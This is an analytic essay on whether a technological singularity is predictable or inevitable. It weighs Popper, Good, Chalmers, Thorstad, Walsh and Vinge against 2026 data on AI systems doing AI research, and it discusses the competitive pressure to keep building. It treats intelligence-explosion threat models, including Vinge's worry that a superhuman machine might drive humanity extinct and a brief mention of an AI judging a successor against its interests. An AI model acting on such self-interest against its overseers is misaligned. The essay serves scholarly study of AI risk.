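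The caterpillar example can mislead, though, because a process that occurs only once may still be predictable from laws about its parts, even if its own past is a poor guide. Astronomers predict the future of our sun quite well from laws of physics tested elsewhere. Popper's view allows for this, but he warns that hardly any real chain of events follows a single law. Even when the wind shakes an apple off a tree, a full explanation needs the wind pressure, the strength of the stalk and the chemistry of the bruise as well as gravity. A case for the singularity would need well-tested laws about how research and machine design work, and no one has found any nearly as reliable as those of physics.

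Perone (2017), in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, accuses Kurzweil's kind of futurism of historicism. He thinks many of the predictions came close and objects only to presenting them as science, concluding that they "aren't scientific by any means". This goes further than Popper's argument. Kurzweil's forecast of calculations per dollar gave figures and dates that anyone can compare with the hardware on sale, so it was testable, even though it did badly. The charge is much more convincing against his statements about destiny.

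An article on Mises Wire mentions the defence that Marx described tendencies and never said they were inevitable, so Popper was wrong to count Marxism as historicism. Kurzweil's supporters could defend him in the same way, but they would have to give up the claim that the singularity must come.

### Predicting what nobody yet knows

In the preface to the book, Popper admits that his original case showed only that historicism is a fruitless method. He then gives an argument that he thinks refutes it:

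1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No one can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore no one can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of historical development, comparable to theoretical physics, on which to base such predictions.
5. Therefore historicism aims at something impossible.

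Few people would dispute step 1. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics, whose discovery changed history in ways that nobody could have foreseen. The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper says that if knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow. A physicist who could write out the next century's theory now would already have it, so it would no longer be a discovery of the next century.

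Popper finds this convincing but does not regard it as a proof. His proof, published elsewhere and only outlined here, is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. By the time the predictor has worked out the answer, the event has already happened. The same limit applies to a society whose members exchange predictions, because the society is itself one large predictor.

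McDonough traces step 2 to Popper's belief that the world is indeterministic, more like a cloud than a clock. If that is right, the argument depends on a disputed thesis about physics. But Popper describes the proof as purely logical, and a calculating machine is about as deterministic as anything can be, so the argument is probably stronger without the assumption of indeterminism.

Popper says his argument excludes only predictions of developments that the growth of knowledge may affect, so economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. This limit exempts many social forecasts, but not a forecast of the singularity, because a singularity would consist mostly of new knowledge.

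### Forecasting a result without the method

The best reply is that people can foresee an achievement without knowing how it will happen. Vinge reasoned this way in 1983. Fisher and Severini point out that he was surer of the singularity than of the technical process leading to it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important".

The reply shows a real gap between steps 2 and 3. Nobody can predict the content of a proof without already having the proof, but one can predict that somebody will prove a theorem without knowing how the proof will go. In the same way, engineers could expect computing to get cheaper without knowing the designs of later chips. Popper's argument therefore does not rule out forecasting a capability. It still applies to anything that depends on the content of the discovery, such as what the new machines would be like or do. Vinge would probably accept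 this, since he also thought that people could not predict what would come after the singularity.

A forecast of this sort needs other support, however, usually a record of people solving similar problems at a similar rate. Chip designers had such a record, and so do people who forecast how well AI systems will do on next year's tests. There is no record of past singularities, unless one widens the word, as Hanson does, to include the Industrial Revolution. So a forecast that machines will acquire a particular skill is easier to defend than a forecast of the runaway growth that might follow.

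Claiming that a singularity must happen also requires more than claiming that it is likely, because new knowledge can prevent events as well as cause them. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population. Similarly, researchers might discover an unsuspected obstacle to machine intelligence, a danger so plain that governments agree to stop developing it, or a cheap way to enforce such an agreement. Someone who thinks a singularity probable only has to judge such discoveries unlikely, while someone who thinks it inevitable has to rule them all out, including those nobody has thought of yet.

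That would require knowing a good deal about the content of future knowledge, and Popper's second step is strongest on this point. Ruling out a discovery is sometimes possible. Physicists, for example, are confident that nobody will invent a perpetual motion machine, because a well-tested law forbids it. But no known law forbids the discoveries that might stop a singularity.

### Technological prediction and prophecy

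Popper distinguished two kinds of prediction. A technological prediction states what people must do to get a certain result, such as how thick a wall must be to withstand a storm. A prophecy forecasts an event that people can do nothing to prevent, such as the storm itself. Silcox's *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places claims about the singularity on the border between the two. Silcox observes that many writers present the singularity both as the inevitable result of advances in computing and as the natural consequence of broader patterns in human knowledge or history. They see it as a product of human ingenuity, which suggests engineering, but also as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason, which suggests something engineers could neither foresee nor control.

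People do mix technological prediction with prophecy when they talk about the singularity, but the two can often be separated. The claim that a machine able to design better machines would start an intelligence explosion is close to a technological prediction, because it concerns what would follow if engineers built something. The claim that engineers will build such a machine and that nothing can stop them is a prophecy. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the other.

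Silcox also looks at stories about life after a singularity, in Iain M. Banks's novels and Bruce Sterling's "The Beautiful and the Sublime". Silcox concludes that to imagine living among intellectually superior machines, we have to be even more sceptical than Popper was about the human ability to understand our own history. Believers in the singularity might take this to support their view that the aftermath is unknowable. But if people understand their history that badly, believers should also be less confident about where it is heading.

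### Devices that defy predictions

Popper's claim that no predictor can foresee its own results resembles a puzzle about machines. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when told it will flash green, and green when told it will flash red. Such a box is easy to build and can be completely deterministic. If a predictor that knew everything about the past and all the laws of nature had to tell the box its prediction, it would seem bound to be right, because the past and the laws determine which light comes on, but also bound to be wrong, because the box does the opposite of what it is told. Philosophers have argued about versions of this puzzle since the 1960s, including I. J. Good, who had introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion.

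Ismael's solution has two parts. First, determinism does not guarantee that such a predictor could exist. In Newton's physics, a list of past events fixes what happens next only if the list is complete, because an unlisted object could always be exerting a force. A predictor inside the universe can keep collecting facts forever but can never establish that it has them all. In Einstein's physics, some influences on a future event come from places so distant that not even light from them has reached the predictor yet.

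The other part concerns the prediction itself, because the box's behaviour depends on what the predictor says. The predictor therefore has to predict its own prediction. Doing so gives it new information, and it must revise its answer, which changes the input to the box again. Extra speed or knowledge makes no difference. But a second observer who keeps quiet can predict what the box will do by listening to what the predictor tells it. So the box's behaviour is determined, and only the predictor that has to reveal its answer is bound to fail.

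An event can therefore be unpredictable for the people involved and still be bound to happen. Even if Popper's argument from knowledge succeeded completely, it would show only that nobody inside history can know that the singularity must come. That would undermine a confident claim of inevitability, but it would not show that the singularity is avoidable.

The puzzle does not imply that all predictions about oneself fail, either. Someone could safely tell the box that its battery will run down, because all it can do in response is choose between two lights. Predictions vary enormously in how much they disturb what they predict. Ismael notes that a forecast of the tides in New Zealand has a negligible effect on them, but that forecasts are very disruptive in social life, where publishing them affects who votes and what investors buy. McDonough gives the example of Marx, whose published account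 of capitalism's weaknesses showed capitalists how to prevent the revolution he had predicted.

Forecasts of a singularity are also public, so they could lead people to prevent it or hasten it. Society, unlike the box, is not wired to contradict its forecasters, so there is no general reason why such forecasts must fail. But anyone who calls the singularity inevitable is claiming that no available response would prevent it, as with the flat battery. Whether that is correct depends on what people can do, particularly on whether rivals could agree to stop.

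### The record of recent AI forecasts

Predictions about AI that came with dates allow a rough test of how well people foresee new capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly all were too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

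| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
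| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

These errors are less independent than they look. Every row depends on how fast AI improved over roughly the same period, so a single misjudgement about the pace could produce all of them. Todd describes making one in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two, but the faster progress continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

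The record gives some support to the view that people can forecast capabilities without knowing the methods. Most of the forecasters got the direction right, and Todd has so far been right that the main sources of improvement would keep working. He and most others also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, since events moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

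Forecasts about mathematics were much less accurate. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 misjudged the date of a breakthrough less than two years away by about 28 years. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Popper would have expected this sort of failure, since the forecasters misjudged how knowledge would grow. It doesn't prove his second step, because Schmidt's success means a correct forecast was evidently possible, although with so many people guessing, somebody was likely to be right by luck.

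Estimates of what AI will do next should take these errors into account. People who expected fast progress have earned more trust than people who expected slow progress, and that makes a singularity somewhat more probable than it seemed in 2024. But the errors do not show that the next round of forecasts will also be too low. Todd had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025, his later forecasts were more accurate, and he thinks one of his revenue forecasts may prove too high.

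None of this bears on whether the progress was necessary. A forecasting error measures the difference between what people expected and what happened. An inevitable event, such as an eclipse, can surprise someone who knows no astronomy, and passengers can use a timetable to predict correctly the arrival of a train that a strike would have stopped. Forecasters' scores cannot show whether AI had to advance as it did, because that depends on what would have happened if investors had lost interest in 2024 or governments had restricted the supply of chips much more severely.

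## Machines that design better machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion describes a mechanism that could cause runaway growth in machine intelligence even if every earlier trend in computing had ended. In the 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Good therefore thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, though he was much less sure that anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine.

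The definition guarantees a first step. If people build a machine that designs better machines than they can, it can design one better than itself, since it is among the machines that people can design. But AI developers work in large teams, and Good compared the machine only with individuals. A machine that designs better than each engineer might still design worse than all of them together, though many copies of it might not. In his abstract, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. An explosion needs many improvements of reasonable size, but the definition leaves open how large the first would be and whether more would follow.

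### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing steps. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries.
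2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ within decades.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

Chalmers gives two reasons for expecting AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. This argument would fail if something nonphysical affected our behaviour and nobody could reproduce it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. This argument would fail if evolution had needed enormous luck. Chalmers thinks both possibilities are unlikely but does not consider the matter settled. He sets aside doubts about whether a machine could really understand or be conscious, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

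The step from human-level AI to AI+, which is AI more intelligent than humans, depends on how people make the first AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but they cannot get more intelligent children by reproducing more skilfully. Copying a brain has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Chalmers expects machine learning to be different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

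The last step, from AI+ to AI++, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Write *G*(*x*) for the intelligence of a system *x*, and *D*(*x*) for the intelligence of the best system that *x* can design. Suppose that people, labelled AI₀, build a machine AI₁ that is δ times as intelligent as they are, with δ greater than 1. The thesis then gives

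*D*(AI₁) ≥ δ·*D*(AI₀) ≥ δ·*G*(AI₁)

The second inequality holds because people built AI₁, so the best system they can design is at least as intelligent as AI₁. So AI₁ can design a machine, AI₂, at least δ times as intelligent as itself. Repeating the argument *n* times gives a machine at least δⁿ times as intelligent as people. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and δ is 1.1, this takes 49 generations. The thesis therefore has to hold only over a limited range, which makes it easier to defend than a claim about all possible minds.

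These multiples depend on how one measures intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, repeated multiplication becomes repeated addition, so the thesis can fail for the same machines. Chalmers therefore requires a scale on which a hundredfold increase would intuitively count as superintelligence. He also offers a version that needs no general measure of intelligence, only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities people care about that rise with it.

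### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. He mentions disinclination, disasters such as nuclear war, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. An AI+ might itself be disinclined to build a successor, because its designers gave it that preference or because it saw that a successor would be against its interests.

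Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean something that prevents an existing capacity from being used. A war that destroys the laboratories would be a defeater, but a natural ceiling just above human intelligence would make a premise false, because the capacity itself would be missing. Chalmers admits that the border is sometimes blurred. An energy shortage, for example, could count either as an obstacle to using a capacity or as a sign that nobody had it. One critic who heard him present the argument, writing for IEET, a technology think tank, took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way, which would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

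The conclusion is therefore conditional, like Good's, and it leaves room for choice. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines will not want to continue. Mild examples already exist. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some of its training work after a security incident, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both urged a slower pace, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Whether rivals could agree to stop altogether is a separate question about competition.

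Chalmers comes closest to accepting that a singularity is inevitable when he considers a single AI+ that greatly values creating still more intelligent systems. He says a defender might claim that such a machine would make a singularity inevitable, and he allows that this may be right if it is the first AI+. If other AI+ systems already exist, they might control it.

An argument also becomes less certain with each uncertain step it adds. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen (2011) multiplied three probabilities: that human-level AI would arrive within a century, that it would then rapidly improve itself, and that this would transform the world. The ranges he considered reasonable gave totals from 0.2% to just over 70%. An enthusiast who gave each step 90% would reach only 73%, or 81% if human-level AI were certain. To be 99% sure of all three steps,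 someone would need to be about 99.7% sure of each.

### When a chain of improvements runs away

Whether repeated improvement becomes an explosion depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. In every chain below, the first machine has an intelligence level of 1 and designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent.

| How the gain changes | First gains | Highest level | Generations to reach 100 |
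|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles each time | 10%, 20%, 40% | No limit | 7 |
| It stays the same | 10%, 10%, 10% | No limit | 49 |
| It keeps 98% of its size | 10%, 9.8%, 9.6% | About 131 | 144 |
| It keeps 90% of its size | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | About 2.65 | Never |
| It halves each time | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | About 1.21 | Never |
| It is 10% divided by the generation number | 10%, 5%, 3.3% | No limit | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |

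Machine capability stays below some ceiling exactly when the percentage gains from each generation have a finite sum. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the gains add up to 20%. The total improvement is about 21%, because each gain applies to an already improved machine. If each gain is instead 90% of the one before, capability still levels off well short of three times its starting level.

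A chain of improvements can continue without a ceiling and still be too slow to count as an explosion. In the last row of the table, doubling the starting level takes about 620 generations. A chain can also reach superintelligence before it hits a ceiling. If each gain is 98% as large as the one before, the proportionality thesis is false, but the machines still pass a hundred times the starting level before they level off. A critic of the thesis therefore has to show that the gains shrink quickly.

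The table counts generations, not years. Forty-nine generations take 49 years if each takes a year, and about four years if each takes a month. Faster hardware could shorten the design cycle without making any machine more intelligent, which is why Chalmers treats a speed explosion as a separate idea. If every generation takes the same time, a fixed percentage gain produces ordinary exponential growth. That could still satisfy Chalmers, who asks for AI++ within decades of AI+ and does not require growth to accelerate.

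### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He challenges the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim, so he places the burden on its defenders to provide correspondingly strong evidence. Anyone who says this growth is inevitable has an even heavier burden, because they must show more than that it is plausible.

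His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first and later catches take longer. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty even if they were better researchers, because it lies in the problem rather than the researcher.

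This slows self-improvement, but it need not stop it, because machines that do research also add to the research effort. The equation for falling research productivity in the chip industry can be adapted to show this. Let *W* be the level of the technology, and suppose that the machines' research effort grows in proportion to *W*^*s*. Then

d*W*/d*t* = *c*·*W*^(1 − β + *s*)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if *s* is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if *s* is smaller. With the chip industry's β of 0.2, a hundredfold improvement in the technology would have to increase effective research effort only about 2.5 times to keep growth exponential. Nobody knows whether 0.2 is right for AI research, but harder ideas alone don't settle the matter.

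Thorstad's point about computing power is a more serious objection to the argument because it concerns *s*. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that computers' intelligence grew as much. If research ability also rose by only a fixed amount with each doubling of computing power, *s* would effectively fall towards zero and the feedback would weaken.

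But "linear" depends on the scale here too. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. This weakens the evidence from games, though not necessarily the evidence from weather forecasting. There is no agreed scale for research ability, so neither side can infer *s* directly from such results.

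Bottlenecks could stop the feedback even if most of the work sped up greatly. If a computer program spends a tenth of its running time on a step that cannot be sped up, making everything else instantaneous makes the whole program only ten times faster. Building factories, mining materials and generating power could limit AI development in the same way. Thorstad adds that energy, money and the laws of physics will rule out some further improvements. Chalmers agrees that there are physical limits but sees little reason to think human brains are near them. A limit would refute his conclusion only if it lay below AI++, and Thorstad does not show that any limit does.

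Thorstad is most persuasive when he examines the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observed that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. It is also unclear why the gap between Turing's design ability and an average person's should count as small. The example gives almost no reason to expect proportionate gains over dozens of generations.

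The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offers a more detailed model, in which intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. This exponential growth requires recalcitrance to fall in proportion to 1/*I*. If the machine later takes over the design work and its effort is proportional to *I*, the growth rate becomes proportional to *I*², and the formula gives infinite intelligence after a finite time.

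Thorstad objects that better hardware isn't the same as greater intelligence, and that the effort behind Moore's law grew steeply instead of staying constant. These objections remove Bostrom's reason for thinking that recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance is constant, the same model gives ordinary exponential growth, and if it rises, growth is slower. The history of chips therefore doesn't support the assumption that recalcitrance will fall for self-improving machines, though Thorstad's criticism doesn't prove that it will rise.

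### Walsh's case for superhuman machines without an explosion

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought that people might have to program much of it painfully themselves. In Chalmers's terms, he accepts AI+ but doubts the step to AI++. Several of his arguments overlap with Thorstad's, but he also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Learning to recognise speech does not teach a program to improve its learning algorithm. People too, he says, find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners in general.

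Walsh supported this by pointing to AI in 2016, when larger data sets and networks had greatly improved speech and image recognition but the algorithms had not improved themselves. That evidence no longer describes AI well, because developers now use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation. The distinction still holds, however, since an AI could do much of this work and still be poor at finding the ideas that later generations need.

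He also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Defenders say that people are special because they can design new intelligence, but this assumes that people are intelligent enough to start the process, which is what the defenders need to show. Chalmers grants that a system less intelligent than humans might begin the chain. The objection still applies to anyone who treats the arrival of human-level AI as proof that an explosion will follow.

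Some of Walsh's other arguments are weaker. He says that a faster-thinking dog still could not play chess, so more speed does not mean more intelligence. But he took the idea from Vinge, who had asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Vinge called machines that merely think faster "weak superhumanity". Walsh also says that if each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can never more than double its intelligence. That figure is correct only if the first improvement is 50%. A first improvement of 10% would give a total gain of 20%, and one of 100% would triple the system's intelligence. Still, he is right that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times without becoming much more intelligent.

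Finally, Walsh points out that no increase in computing power lets ordinary computers solve undecidable problems, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Many other problems get harder so quickly that even exponential growth in power can't keep up. But people face the same limits and still design machines, using imperfect methods. The argument would limit an intelligence explosion only if designing a better AI were a problem of this kind, and he doesn't show that it is.

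### The charge that belief in the singularity rests on faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord question whether anyone has proper grounds for expecting the singularity. They describe three bases for believing in something momentous and unseen. A rationalist demands a proof or deductive argument, an empiricist demands direct perception of the event, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. In their view, believers in the singularity have no sound argument and cannot perceive a future event, so they are fideists. They add that fideism has a doubtful reputation even in religion and no place in science or engineering.

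They also cited as evidence against the singularity that, in 2011, a bright toddler could use natural language far better than any machine. Machines now carry out long tasks from written instructions, so anyone who counted the earlier failure as evidence against the singularity should count this success as some evidence for it.

In a published response, Vinge agreed that pure rationalism was useless here, but said it was not much use anywhere outside mathematics. Science works best by combining reasoning with experiments that eliminate wrong ideas quickly, and he conceded that such experiments are rarely possible for future technology. He recommended considering several scenarios and watching for risks, symptoms and benchmarks that would indicate which one was coming true. He didn't mind if some of the people involved had a little faith, because entrepreneurs without it would fail less often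 but also innovate less.

Vinge's answer is convincing as a defence of taking the singularity seriously. The three bases leave out the evidence behind most reasonable forecasts, which makes an event more or less probable without proving it or showing it directly. A doctor's prognosis that a patient will recover is not an act of faith, even though the doctor has no proof and cannot see the recovery yet. The charge is stronger against someone who says that the singularity must happen, since certainty requires something much closer to a proof. Vinge's method of comparing scenarios cannot provide a proof, and he did not claim in his response that it could.

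### AI research done by AI in 2026

Some of the benchmarks that Vinge wanted to watch now come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, estimates how much of the company's research its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work with full autonomy in any measured area. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks.

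OpenAI measured how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, finished research tasks unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives these estimates:

| Human working time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the rise. Researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind recent models. But some of those working on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding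 agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

Anthropic measured judgement similarly, by comparing Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is more directly relevant to Walsh's distinction than the volume of code, because choosing what to try next is a large part of improving a system.

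These results support Chalmers's second premise fairly well. Developers built current AI with machine learning, a method they have extended, and the resulting systems help them extend it further. The results also support the first link in the chain from AI+ to AI++, because newer systems contribute more to the design of their successors than older ones did. They provide less evidence about whether each successor improves by a proportionate amount.

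Estimates of how much AI agents increase researchers' output vary. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was of similar quality, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output were proportional to headcount, this would imply that agents multiply output by about 1.7.

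A similar increase in the pace at which the models themselves improve is harder to find. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that agent work per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of an index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, put the pace at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only about 17% higher, and the two figures cover different periods. Most of the increase in agent work was also too recent to have had much effect on finished models, so these figures neither confirm nor rule out an acceleration.

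Thorstad's bottlenecks may explain part of the gap between activity and progress. If the 26% of research that Claude leads took no time and the rest continued at its old speed, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The rest has probably sped up too, since Claude collaborates in most of it, but tasks that are hard to automate will take a growing share of the time. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects such tasks to limit progress, and that computing power could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

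Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Even complete records from 2026 could not settle the proportionality thesis, because chains of machines that start almost identically can end very differently. A chain whose first two gains in intelligence are 10% and 9.8% could eventually pass a hundred times its starting level, while one whose first two gains are 10% and 9% might never triple it. To tell such chains apart, researchers would have to measure the gain in each of many generations and separate the machines' contribution from that of additional staff and hardware. Measuring the share of research that AI performs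 would not be enough, because that share can never exceed 100%, whether or not the machines' intelligence keeps growing.

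## Competition and the claim that someone will build it

Even if machines could design ever better machines, people might decide not to let them. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely obstacle to superintelligence. Vinge had argued in 1993 that people would always be motivated to continue, because anyone who stopped would lose to someone who didn't.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge put the argument in three sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

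1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage over rivals.
2. The advantage is so great that if some people give up an advance, others will pursue it.
3. Forbidding an advance therefore changes only who gets it first.
4. If a singularity is possible, a series of such advances leads to it.
5. Therefore, if a singularity is possible, it will happen.

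Step 1 is plausible for most automation but doubtful for the last advance in the series. A company that automates its accounting spends less on it. But Vinge writes in the same paper that a machine far more intelligent than people would not be their tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, and that it might drive humanity extinct. If he is right, the final advance brings its maker no advantage, and a competitor who understood this would have a good reason to stop just before it.

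Vinge offers a possible answer elsewhere in the paper. He expects the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved, who may think they are only adjusting some parameters. Rivals who cannot tell which step will trigger it will take each one for the advantage it brings. With this addition the argument works, but it depends on ignorance of the danger as well as on competition. People can reduce that ignorance, and AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

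He also applied the argument to safety. He thought any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. A ban on artificial intelligence would also miss much of the relevant work, because people who improve networks and interfaces may bring superhuman intelligence closer without realising it.

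Step 2 requires that someone else always have the means to continue. The blogger Borretti doubts this in *On Inevitability* (2026). He counts only two companies at the frontier of AI, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move it slightly forward, and only two countries in the race, the United States and China. He leaves out Google, but a third company hardly changes his point. The fewer organisations are able to build the machine, the more likely it is that all of them hold back. If each had a 95% chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all would do so would be about 90% with two organisations but only 36% with twenty.

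The number of capable organisations may not stay small, however. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in a 2025 interview that once computing gets cheap enough, any PhD student can experiment with ideas that only large laboratories could test before. Building the most advanced systems may get more expensive every year while reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. If a singularity requires a fixed amount of computing, more and more people will be able to afford it unless governments control the supply of chips.

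### Kurzweil and Joy on giving up a technology

Kurzweil made competition part of his law of accelerating returns, writing in 2001 that the "economic imperative of a competitive marketplace" drives technology forward. Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation* quotes him as saying that to stop this advance, people would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". The article is sympathetic to Kurzweil but says this repeal is already well under way, so even a supporter can think that competition might not last.

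Kurzweil's claim is about the advance of computing as a whole, and it is reasonable at that scale. But market economies regularly ban particular products and remain market economies. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led manufacturers around the world to stop making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and chemical companies kept competing to sell the replacements. Preventing a singularity might require a ban on one kind of machine, which is a much smaller change than ending capitalism.

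He had already debated a proposal of this kind. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an article in *Wired* magazine about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter atom by atom) and robotics. Joy feared these technologies because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. He recommended "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. He cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, since the technologies were mostly commercial and inspectors would have to examine companies' secrets, but he did not think it impossible.

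In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole, because it was the result of many separate projects to make things smaller. Giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Broad bans would also drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves.

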